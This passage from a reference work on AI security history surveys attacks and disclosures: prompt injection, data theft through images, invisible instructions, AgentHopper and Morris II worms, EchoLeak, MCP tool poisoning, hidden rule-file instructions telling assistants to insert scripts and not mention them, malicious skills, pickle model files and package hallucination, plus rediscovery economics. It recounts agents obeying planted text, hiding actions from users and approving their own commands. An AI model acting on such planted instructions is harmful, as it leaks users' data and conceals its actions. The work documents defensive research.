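Rehberger probably holds the last of these. In August 2025 he published AgentHopper, a test virus that targeted coding agents, including GitHub Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro. An infected agent added the planted text to other projects on the programmer's computer and uploaded them, so that another programmer's agent would read it. The agents' makers had already fixed the flaws it used. It spread only in his tests, and nobody is known to have released a worm of this kind to attack the public.

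### Whether EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack

Aim Security called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability when it published the flaw in June 2025. "Zero-click" comes mainly from phone spyware, where it describes an attack that succeeds without the victim doing anything. EchoLeak does not quite meet that standard, because the victim had to ask Copilot a question. It does meet the looser standard most people now apply to AI assistants, which is that the attack works without the victim clicking on, opening or otherwise interacting with what the attacker sent.

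The best-known rivals are two attacks on Microsoft's Copilot from August 2024. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security vendor Zenity, presented one of them at the Black Hat conference. The attacker sent an employee an email, which did not need to be opened. When the employee asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's account number instead. The attack reached the victim in the same way as EchoLeak, but Copilot sent nothing out by itself, and the attacker gained only if the employee believed the answer and paid.

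Rehberger published his attack later that month. The victim asked Copilot to summarise an email or document containing planted instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's other messages for something valuable, such as a login code, and hid it in a link using invisible characters. The victim had to click the link to send the data. EchoLeak required neither a click nor a request about the attacker's own message.

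Neither of these attacks disproves Aim's claim, but two earlier ones by Rehberger come closer to doing so. His 2023 attack on Bing Chat didn't require the victim to click on anything from the attacker. If the planted text was a comment on somebody else's page, the victim only had to open that page and use the assistant. In November 2023 he described an attack on Google's Bard that he had carried out with Kai Greshake and Joseph Thacker. The attacker shared a document with the victim, and when the victim used Bard to consult it, Bard leaked the conversation through an image. Google allowed images only from its own addresses, so the researchers passed the data through a Google scripting service.

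| Attack | Published | What the victim had to do | What happened without a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Rehberger) | June 2023 | Open a page with the planted text and chat | Data left through an image |
| Bard (Rehberger and others) | November 2023 | Use Bard to consult a document the attacker had shared | Data left through an image |
| Microsoft Copilot (Zenity) | August 2024 | Ask for bank details, then pay the wrong account | Copilot gave a false answer |
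| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Rehberger) | August 2024 | Ask about the attacker's message, then click a link | Copilot gathered the data |
| EchoLeak (Aim) | June 2025 | Ask Copilot about a subject the email covered | Data left through an image |

The Morris II worm also counts against the broad claim. The paper describing it had "zero-click worms" in its title 15 months before EchoLeak, and one version of the worm needed no action from the user because the assistant processed incoming email automatically. The researchers had tested it only on their own application, so a company could reasonably call a later attack the first on a real product.

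Aim's claim is too broad, since data had leaked from Bing Chat without a click two years earlier. Judging by these cases, EchoLeak appears to be the first published attack in which an outsider could email someone at a company and receive that person's private data from a widely used assistant without the victim opening the email, asking about it or clicking on anything. This was an advance because an attacker can choose whom to email but has to wait for someone to visit a page.

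### The firsts by group

The table below, compiled for this reference, has 17 rows. Vendors working alone account for two, independent researchers for eight (five of them Rehberger's), and joint teams for six. No row belongs to universities alone, although university researchers did much of the work in the joint teams. The number of rows depends on how finely one divides the classes, and EchoLeak has its own row only because the table treats theft by unopened email as a separate class. "Mock" marks a demonstration on an application the finders built.

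| Class | Kind of first | Finder | Group | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Private report | Preamble | Vendor | 3 May 2022 |
| Prompt injection | Public demonstration | Branch and colleagues | Joint | 5 September 2022 |
| Prompt injection | Name | Willison | Independent | 12 September 2022 |
| Prompt injection | Deployed product (Twitter bot) | Twitter users | Others | 15 September 2022 |
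| Indirect prompt injection | Public demonstration (mock) and name | Greshake's team | Joint | February 2023 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployed product (Bing Chat) | Greshake's team | Joint | By May 2023 |
| Theft through images | Private report | Rehberger | Independent | Early April 2023 |
| Theft through images | Public demonstration and deployed product (ChatGPT) | Samoilenko | Independent | By 14 April 2023 |
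| Invisible instructions | Public demonstration and deployed product (ChatGPT) | Goodside | Independent | January 2024 |
| Invisible instructions | Name (ASCII smuggling) | Rehberger | Independent | January 2024 |
| Lasting instructions | Public demonstration (mock) | Greshake's team | Joint | By May 2023 |
| Lasting instructions | Private report and deployed product (ChatGPT) | Rehberger | Independent | May 2024 |
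| Lasting instructions | Name (SpAIware) | Rehberger | Independent | September 2024 |
| Self-spreading prompts | Public demonstration (mock) | Greshake's team | Joint | By May 2023 |
| Self-spreading prompts | Name (Morris II) | Cohen, Bitton and Nassi | Joint | March 2024 |
| Self-spreading prompts | Deployed product (coding agents) | Rehberger | Independent | August 2025 |
| Theft by unopened email | Private report and deployed product (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Aim Security | Vendor | Reported January 2025, published June 2025 |

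## Who first found flaws in models, their files and the software around them

Prompt injection works only on models that follow instructions, but researchers were attacking machine learning long before such models existed. They fooled classifiers, corrupted training data and copied models through their public interfaces. University researchers did most of this work, often with co-authors at technology companies, when hardly anyone sold security for AI. Vendors have a stronger claim to finding flaws first in the packages, files and tools around a model. They occasionally found a new class of flaw, but more often they showed a known class in a new place or looked for proof that attackers were using it.

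### Attacks on the models themselves

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, dates to at least 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington analysed how spammers could change their messages to get past a filter that learns from examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and six co-authors, showed that image-recognition networks had a similar weakness and that the alterations could be too small for a person to notice. The team came from Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, so the founding paper on adversarial examples in modern networks was joint work between companies and universities.

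The best-known explanation of adversarial examples came entirely from Google. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every input by a tiny amount *e*, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the total by *e* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An image has thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see may add up to a large error.

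Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, used it against a spam filter in 2008. The paper usually cited is *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), in which Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov, of the universities of Cagliari and Tübingen, calculated which false examples would harm a classifier most.

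Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which leaves a model working normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017). Their model recognised road signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a certain sticker on it for a speed limit sign.

Membership inference reveals whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. Reza Shokri and three co-authors, from Cornell and the French public research institute Inria, introduced the attack in a 2016 preprint and tested it on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

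Model extraction copies a model by sending it queries and studying the outputs. Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research studied a version of the problem in 2005, and Florian Tramèr and four other university researchers copied models from commercial services in 2016. Simple models can be copied with school algebra. A logistic regression model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one constant, all unknown to the attacker. Each output that includes an exact probability gives the attacker one equation, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

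An attacker may also recover a model's training data. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart, all at universities, reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to repeat hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, some of them with people's contact details. Several members of that team worked at Google, OpenAI or Apple.

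No security vendor produced any of these founding papers. Corporate laboratories, as well as universities, contributed to the work on adversarial examples, model extraction and training data. Those companies had the large models and the staff to study them, and they published the results much as a university would.

### Bugs in machine-learning frameworks

Academics paid less attention to ordinary programming errors. The 2019 survey *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* found that most research concerned leaks of private data and wrong classifications, and called for more work on the software itself.

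Two groups published such bugs in 2017, and a university team was still the first. *Summoning Demons*, by Stevens, Suciu and colleagues at the University of Maryland, came out in January. The team used fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs to see which make it fail. Three of the bugs received CVE numbers, and the developers of the affected software released patches.

In November 2017, *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues) reported 15 CVEs affecting the frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. Two of the four authors worked for the Chinese security vendor Qihoo 360 and the others for the universities of Georgia and Virginia. The paper's table lists all 15 flaws in packages the frameworks depended on, 11 of them in OpenCV, an image-handling library. In one case, OpenCV set aside a fixed amount of memory for an image's colours but did not check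 the amount specified in the image file. A file that specified a false amount could overwrite neighbouring memory, and the team used this to take control of a sample image classifier.

Xiao and colleagues played down the earlier work, writing that the Maryland team had found no flaws that OpenCV's developers confirmed. That criticism covers only one library, and the Maryland team also got bugs fixed. Neither group discovered a new class of flaw, since programmers had been making these memory errors for decades, but both showed that such errors mattered in machine-learning software. Xiao's team, which included a vendor, reported five times as many CVEs as the Maryland team.

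### Package hallucination

The vendors' best claim to have discovered a new class of flaw is package hallucination. Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a programmer asks a language model for help, it sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker who learns the invented name can register it, upload malware under it and wait for the model to recommend it to someone else.

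Lanyado (2023) described this attack in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* while working for the security vendor Vulcan Cyber. He asked ChatGPT popular how-to questions from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, and each time asked it for more packages. ChatGPT recommended at least one unpublished package for more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, which runs JavaScript, and for more than 80 of 227 about Python. He then published a harmless package under one of the invented names. When he posed as a second user and asked a similar question, ChatGPT recommended his package.

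The nearest earlier warning dates from 2021. According to *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), people were already considering that year whether code-writing models might recommend malicious packages or packages with misspelled names. An early assessment rated the risk as low and did not explicitly consider names that a model had made up. The only previous tests of package hallucination that Spracklen's team discusses are Lanyado's.

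Spracklen and five colleagues, all at American universities, did the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They had 16 models produce 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. An attacker gains nothing from a name that a model invents only once, but *Package Hallucinations*, a later summary by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), reported that about 45% of the invented names came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt.

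Spracklen's team says Lanyado's rate was five times higher than theirs, but the two rates measure different things. Lanyado counted the questions that produced at least one invented package, which were at least 28% of his total. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* puts the share at almost 30%, though it also gives a slightly larger number of questions. Spracklen's team divided the number of invented packages by the number of packages recommended. If each package had an independent 5% chance of being invented, a question that produced seven packages would have about a 30% chance of including an invented one. The vendor's small test and the academics' large one may therefore agree quite well.

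Lanyado had moved to another vendor, Lasso Security, by the time he wrote the second post. According to Willison's (2024) summary of the post, several models had recommended "huggingface-cli", which is not the package's correct name, so Lanyado published a harmless package under the incorrect name in January 2024. It received 30,000 downloads in three months. This suggests that a criminal could have reached many computers, although the figure does not show how many of the downloads began with a model's advice.

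The problem persists in newer models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov, an independent researcher, repeated the academic study on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates from 4.62% to 6.10%. One of the models was DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, so the wide gap between commercial and open models had disappeared in this small group. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of those names would not need to know which model the victim used.

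The same paper looks for signs that attackers are exploiting the flaw. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. The models may have learned these names before the registries removed the packages, so this does not prove that anyone chose them because a model had invented them. An experiment found that publishing invented names had no measurable effect on how soon people registered them. Lanyado can claim to have been the first to describe and demonstrate the flaw, but there is still little evidence that criminals have used it.

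Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages, credits "slopsquatting", the term most people now use, to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, not to a vendor. It says Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package index Ecosyste.ms, made the term popular.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) extends the attack from packages to GitHub code repositories, whose addresses combine an owner's name and a project's name. All six models tested sometimes used the project's name for both parts. An attacker could therefore register owner names that match newly popular projects without querying a model. Depending on the project, the single best guess would match between 9% and 35% of the false addresses.

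Package hallucination descends from typosquatting, in which criminals register misspelled versions of popular package names. It should still count as a new class because the mistake comes from the model rather than the programmer's typing. A programmer who checks that the package exists will find it, because the attacker has already registered it.

### Model files that run code

In December 2022, HiddenLayer published a post on malicious pickle files subtitled "The New ML Model Attack Vector". The weakness in pickle was at least 20 years old by then, though using it to attack models was fairly new.

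Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. One instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another runs that function on data the file supplies. Ordinary files need these instructions too, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs commands on the victim's computer as soon as the victim opens the file.

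Epler (2002), in *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module*, posted a working attack to a Python mailing list. Willison (2009) linked to an explanation of the danger, and Made of Bugs' *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* (2011) repeated the warning after its author found a project that accepted pickled data from untrusted sources. Later that year, Slaviero (2011), in *Sour Pickles*, called the problem a known flaw but wrote that published attacks were only simple examples. He supplied tools and rules for building reliable attacks. One of his methods added instructions at the start of a file and left the original contents intact, so the program that opened it would still run normally.

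Ten years later, the vendor Trail of Bits applied all this to AI. *Never a dill moment* (2021) pointed out that many machine-learning models are pickle files and that people download them from strangers. The company released Fickling, a tool that can inspect a pickle file safely or insert code into it, and used it to make a model that, when loaded, sent the contents of the user's folder to a remote server. Trail of Bits wrote that security specialists had known about the weakness for some time.

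The company reported its concerns to the maintainers of the framework PyTorch in January 2021. They replied within two days that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. The research had more effect on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022) reports that Hugging Face later introduced a scanner for uploaded files. Hugging Face also developed safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers and cannot run code.

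Wickens and colleagues at HiddenLayer combined two known ideas in their post. They hid ransomware in the weights of a small image-recognition model and used a pickle file to extract and start it. Each weight has 32 bits, and the last few barely affect its value. Replacing the last eight bits of a weight of about −0.0078 changed it by only 0.00000024. The model's largest layer had 2,359,296 weights, enough to hide 2.4 megabytes at eight bits each. Wickens and colleagues credited the hiding method to an earlier paper, *EvilModel*, and called Fickling "arguably much better" than their own tool for inserting code. Rehberger also experimented with pickle files in 2022 and credited Trail of Bits and a talk at the hackers' conference DEF CON in his *Machine Learning Attack Series*.

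Vendors then looked for signs that criminals were doing the same. Two weeks after the ransomware post, HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) described three malicious files that had appeared in public repositories that year, each designed to give an attacker control of the victim's computer. HiddenLayer did not say that any of them was a working model, and it said it could not be certain they had been used in real attacks. The addresses the files contacted had links to other malware, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

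In early 2024 JFrog, which sells tools for managing and checking software, counted about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. Its post, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, says most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bounty hunters to show that code would run, though the title suggests a campaign against data scientists. The main example opened a connection to an address on a South Korean research network, and the page for a related model told people not to download it. JFrog let the model connect from a decoy computer to the model owner's server, but nobody sent a command before the connection closed a day later.

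A case from February 2025 looks more hostile. The security vendor ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that gave a fixed network address control of any computer that loaded them. Both were pickle files that had been damaged, deliberately or accidentally, but Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so it executed the harmful ones before it reached the damage. *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's collection of such incidents, records that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and that Picklescan's developers improved their checking tool.

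Academics came to malicious models later and built on the vendors' work. *Models Are Codes* (2024), an attempt to measure the problem systematically across model libraries, takes its two main routes of attack from reports by security researchers. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) described a further step called Sleepy Pickle, in which code in the file alters the model as it loads instead of attacking the computer, making the model's users the victims.

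Trail of Bits therefore has a good claim to showing a known class of flaw in a new place. None of the vendors has an equally good claim to the first proof of an attack in the wild, because HiddenLayer could not confirm an attack and most of JFrog's examples were tests. Oligo's discovery of ShadowRay, a campaign on clusters of AI servers, is a much clearer case of a vendor finding criminals during an attack.

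### Tool poisoning

When a model uses tools through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), each tool comes with a description of when and how to use it. The model reads the whole description, but many applications show the user only a short version.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, showed how an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description. Invariant, a vendor founded by ETH Zurich researchers, gave the code editor Cursor a tool presented as a way to add two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login key first and pass it to the tool as an extra input. Cursor asked the user for permission to run the tool but did not show the full input, so the user could not see the stolen key.

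In a second test, Invariant connected Cursor to a trustworthy email tool as well as its own malicious one. In the malicious tool's description, Invariant wrote that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor sent the user's messages to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The malicious tool never had to run, because the model had already read its description. Invariant also warned that a tool's owner could change its description after the user had approved it.

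Invariant itself classed tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, which Greshake's team had described two years earlier. The company also compared the change after approval to an old problem with software packages. Tool poisoning was therefore a known class of attack in a new setting, which was important because people were connecting agents to tools written by strangers. ChatGPT's plugins had used descriptions in a similar way since 2023, so somebody may have tried the attack on an earlier system.

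The announcement also served Invariant's business. It called the flaw critical and ended by recommending the company's products, and ten days later Invariant Labs launched a scanner for the flaw in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). But Invariant also gave advice that required no purchase, telling developers to show users the full descriptions and to reject any that changed after approval. Willison shared the research with his readers that month and agreed that the danger was serious.

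### Hidden instructions in rule files

Two weeks before Invariant's announcement, another vendor had found that attackers could also hide instructions in the rule files that coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read. Programmers use these files to tell the assistant how to write code for a project. They share the files with each other and may not examine them closely.

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, described how researchers at Pillar Security hid instructions in a rule file using invisible Unicode characters. According to SC Media, the instructions were to add a script from an outside source to any web page the assistant wrote, and not to mention it. The hidden text also included a claim that company policy required the script. When the researchers asked for a simple web page, both Copilot and Cursor followed the instructions, so a programmer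 who read only the assistant's explanation would not have known that the script was there.

Pillar called this a new attack vector, but only the location was new. Goodside had already used invisible text against ChatGPT, and Greshake's team had hidden instructions for Copilot in a software package. The rule file is an unusually good hiding place, though, because an assistant is supposed to obey it, whereas it can reasonably ignore an order in an email.

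Pillar reported the problem to Cursor in February 2025 and to GitHub in March. Cursor replied that its platform did not have a vulnerability. On 1 May, GitHub (2025) began to display a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub referred readers to Pillar's research when it announced the warning, so Pillar almost certainly influenced the change. The warning helps people who view the file on GitHub's website, but it does not stop an assistant from reading the hidden text.

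### Malicious agent skills

The latest candidate is the malicious agent skill. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with code, that an agent follows to do a particular job. People share skills through public registries such as ClawHub, which serves the assistant OpenClaw.

It is not clear who first demonstrated a malicious skill, but Jamieson O'Reilly was among the earliest, with a test add-on for OpenClaw. Real attacks followed almost immediately. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 report in which Cisco said that one campaign, ClawHavoc, had placed more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about a fifth of the registry.

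Academic researchers soon produced larger surveys. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. This is far below Cisco's figure, but the two do not conflict, because Cisco described one registry after a large campaign, whereas the academic team drew on a much bigger collection and counted only confirmed cases. Any quoted rate for malicious skills therefore needs to be accompanied by its registry and date.

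*MalSkillBench* (2026) gives the best evidence on whether these skills are a new class. It sorted 703 malicious skills collected from public ClawHub repositories. Of these, 607 (86.3%) appeared useful but told the user or agent to first install another program, which was the malware. The skills then did what malicious packages have done for years, such as stealing passwords. The paper concludes that most of the sample was ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. A few skills were more unusual, including two that rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals, which has no close equivalent in a normal software package.

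The 703 skills came largely from a few campaigns, so they reflect what those attackers preferred rather than everything a skill could do. Counts of malicious skills also leave out skills that may be dangerous without being malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) highlights benign skills that have more power than they need, and cites a study in which most of 473 popular skills would carry out a malicious action under some configuration.

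Malicious skills are therefore mostly a known class of attack in a new place. Solid evidence of their use in real attacks appeared quickly, unlike for tool poisoning and rule-file attacks, and *Beyond Maliciousness* credits vendor research with documenting live campaigns.

### Verdicts

The table, compiled for this reference, lists a verdict on each class. "Early work" means the work discussed above. Others may have found the same flaws earlier without publishing them.

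| Class | Early work | Group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Dalvi and colleagues (2004); Szegedy and colleagues (2013) | University; joint | New class |
| Data poisoning | Berkeley group (2008); Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) | University | New class |
| Backdoors | Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) | University | New form of poisoning |
| Membership inference | Shokri and colleagues (2016) | University | New class |
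| Model extraction | Lowd and Meek (2005); Tramèr and colleagues (2016) | Joint; university | New class |
| Recovery of training data | Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015); Carlini and colleagues (2020) | University; joint | New class |
| Bugs in frameworks | *Summoning Demons* (January 2017); Xiao and colleagues (November 2017) | University; joint | Known class in a new place |
| Package hallucination | Lanyado at Vulcan Cyber (June 2023) | Vendor | New class, related to typosquatting; little proof of criminal use |
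| Model files that run code | Epler (2002) for pickle; Trail of Bits (2021) for models | Independent; vendor | Known class in a new place; early reports of criminal use uncertain |
| Tool poisoning in MCP | Invariant Labs (April 2025) | Vendor | Known class in a new place |
| Hidden instructions in rule files | Pillar Security (March 2025) | Vendor | Known class in a new place |
| Malicious agent skills | First demonstration unclear; O'Reilly among the earliest (early 2026) | Independent | Mostly a known class in a new place; vendors documented real attacks |

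## Whether the flaws would have been found anyway

Being the first to report a flaw matters less if somebody else would have reported it a week later. If a vendor gets a flaw fixed in an AI assistant when another researcher was about to report it, users are protected only a few days sooner. Crediting the vendor with protecting everyone who uses the product from then on overstates its impact.

The size of the overstatement depends on how often a second party independently finds the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. Researchers have measured this rate for ordinary software, but nobody has published a comparable figure for AI products.

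### The head start

Suppose other people would find and report a flaw at an average rate of *r* times a year. The expected wait until one of them does so is 1/*r* years, which is the first finder's head start. If fixing the flaw prevents harm worth *H* a year and publishing it causes harm worth *P*, the harm avoided is

*H* × (1/*r*) − *P*

Suppose a hypothetical flaw does $100,000 of damage a year. If others would report it once every ten years on average, *r* is 0.1, the head start is ten years and the first report prevents $1 million of damage. If others would report it six times a year on average, *r* is 6, the head start is two months and the first report prevents about $17,000 of damage. In this second case, the early report would do more harm than good if attackers used the published account to do $30,000 of damage to customers who had not yet updated.

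*P* should include only harm that would not have happened otherwise, though. The next finder would probably have published too, and customers would then have lost much of the $30,000 two months later.

### How often people rediscover flaws in ordinary software

Studies usually report the share of flaws that others find within a year, not *r* itself. If the rate is constant, that share is 1 − e^(−*r*), so *r* is −ln(1 − share).

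One well-known estimate comes from Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that belonged to a private research group. In the median year, other people found and published 5.7% of the flaws that the group was still keeping secret.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied flaws that people had reported to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had been rediscovered. Naked Security reported at the time that the paper's first version had put the figure at 15% to 20%. The researchers lowered it after they found that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own testing software, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

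| Estimate | Others find it within a year | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon, median year | 5.7% | 17 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 8.7 years |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 7.4 years |
| Herr and colleagues, first version | 15% to 20% | 4.5 to 6.2 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 4.0 years |
| Invented flaw with three more reports in six months | 99.8% | 2 months |

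The longest head start in the table is doubtful even on RAND's own data. Ablon also estimates that flaws in the collection stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. At a constant rate, others would have found about 13.5% of the flaws each year, more than twice the median of 5.7%. A median doesn't reflect how high the rate was in the worst years, which may explain part of the gap.

The figures from Herr and colleagues probably also overstate the head start. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the count of duplicates stops there. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month. If reports had kept arriving at that rate, the average wait would have been about 14 months instead of nearly nine years. The true figure may lie anywhere between, because the rate also falls as people find the easy flaws again, leaving the hard ones.

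This mixture of easy and hard flaws makes any average misleading. If half of all flaws have a head start of six months and the other half have one of 20 years, the average head start is just over ten years. But the average rate is about one report a year, which would suggest a head start of one year. A finder's total impact could come almost entirely from a few hard flaws.

Product changes can also shorten the head start, because a rewrite of the software may remove the flaw before anyone else would have found it. If such rewrites happen at random, every two years on average, a 17-year head start shrinks to about 1.8 years. Makers of AI assistants and coding agents have been changing them quickly, so the longest head starts in the table are implausible for these products.

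### Whether attackers would have found the flaw

The model assumes a fixed yearly harm, but a flaw does no harm until an attacker knows about it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, argues that a report's value depends on the chance that an attacker would find the flaw before the maker's own experts could find and fix it. If attackers find the flaw at a rate of *a* per year, the model can include the probability that they find it before the next honest finder, which is *a*/(*a* + *r*). When the two rates are equal, users are in danger for only half of the head start on average.

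Finders may prevent little harm even when the rate of rediscovery is low. The software may contain so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one, and an attacker who loses one flaw can then use another. Ablon gives this as a reason why disclosing a flaw might protect people only modestly. Eric Rescorla had argued more broadly in 2005, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, that finding and patching flaws had little long-term benefit.

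The browser study reached the more hopeful conclusion that finding and fixing flaws clearly makes it harder for attackers to find any. Rescorla's doubt applies more strongly to prompt injection. OpenAI spent years closing routes by which ChatGPT could leak data through images, but researchers kept finding new ones. Closing one route would have delayed a determined attacker, but probably would not have stopped them from getting the data.

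### Duplicate discoveries in AI products

The clearest case of rediscovery in an AI product is CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot. Copilot could change files in a programmer's project without asking, including its own settings file. An attacker could plant text that made Copilot turn on automatic approval of all commands and then run a program the attacker chose.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. A few weeks later Microsoft told him it was already tracking the issue. Persistent Security's *Part III* (2025) says the company had also reported it in June, so the two reports were at most four weeks apart. Rehberger and Persistent Security each credit the other with a parallel discovery. Rehberger adds that Ari Marzouk seems to have found the flaw too, and The Hacker News (2025) lists it among Marzouk's findings, but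 neither account dates his report. The vulnerability database dbugs credits four people, presumably including Rehberger, Marzouk and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security. None of the finders' accounts names a fourth.

Microsoft released the fix on 12 August. It had reports from both Rehberger and Persistent Security by the end of June, so the fix would probably have come out in the same month if only one of them had found the flaw. At least one finder worked at a vendor and at least one was independent, so the same is true of the two groups, and neither was more than a few weeks ahead of the other.

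GitHub's own staff were also looking for flaws. The Stack reported that Michael Stepankin, a GitHub researcher, had described similar weaknesses in Copilot's chat extension. Any estimate of how much sooner an outsider found a flaw than someone else would have must therefore also consider the company's own employees.

A duplicate report can still be useful. Microsoft asked Rehberger for anything else he knew, and he pointed out other files that Copilot could edit with the same effect. Persistent Security also reported the problem to GitLab, which fixed its own coding agent before releasing it to the public. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) includes an assessment CISA made the day after the fix, which lists no known exploitation.

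Rehberger and Elad Beber of the vendor Cymulate both found the flaw in Anthropic's filesystem server, which lets an agent work with files in folders the user has approved. Willison explains that the server checked only whether a file's path began with the name of an approved folder. An agent with permission to use a folder called "work" could therefore also read one called "work-private". Programmers have often made this mistake in other software, and anyone who reviews the server's code for security has a good chance of spotting it.

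People have also rediscovered whole classes of flaw within months. Goodside made prompt injection famous four months after Preamble had privately reported it to OpenAI, and Samoilenko and Rehberger each found a way to steal data through images, days apart.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

Calculating a rate would require knowing how many flaws had a single finder as well as how many had several. The cases above are known only because the people involved chose to mention each other. When a maker closes a report as a duplicate, the researcher usually has nothing to publish and may never learn who found the flaw first. PromptArmor reported that planted text could make GitHub's command-line Copilot download and run malware. In the reply quoted in PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*, GitHub called this "a known issue" but did not say who had found it earlier.

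Even for ordinary software, there are poor records of when more than one party finds the same flaw. Two parties found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities credits only one. Herr and colleagues approached more than a dozen companies and projects, and some, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, talked to them but supplied no records. A flaw in an AI assistant that runs on its maker's servers may have no public entry at all, let alone a record of duplicate discoveries.

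The makers could settle the question, since their bounty programmes have to identify duplicate reports to avoid paying twice for the same flaw. Yearly totals of valid and duplicate reports, without names, would be enough for a rough estimate.

### AI-assisted search in 2026

All the estimates in the table date from before language models could search code for flaws. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that the custom of giving a maker 90 days to prepare a fix assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in that time. That assumption was reasonable at the rate of rediscovery RAND estimated, but it is much weaker when many people can run the same few models over the same code.

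Wiz's work on PHP shows how fast the search has become. According to the timeline Willison reproduces, the firm's researchers found the first flaw with AI assistance, confirmed a day later that it let an outsider run code on websites built with Drupal, and confirmed the same for WordPress the day after that. The fix came 58 days after Wiz's report, and by then Calif had reported the issues too. If Calif found the same flaws, Wiz's lead was less than two months, even though programmers had been examining PHP for decades.

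Developers can also use AI models to search their own software for flaws. After an outsider reported problems in Datasette, Willison's database tool, he and a colleague audited it with three models and found what he calls "some very subtle bugs". They spent almost a week on the fixes.

Finding flaws faster protects people only once the flaws are fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let selected companies use its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their software. Lbath and colleagues note that Anthropic reported thousands of high- and critical-severity findings that month. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that "almost none" had been patched. He found the data suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Only two months had passed, so many fixes may have been unfinished. But the number of findings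 is a poor measure of how many people the project had protected by then.

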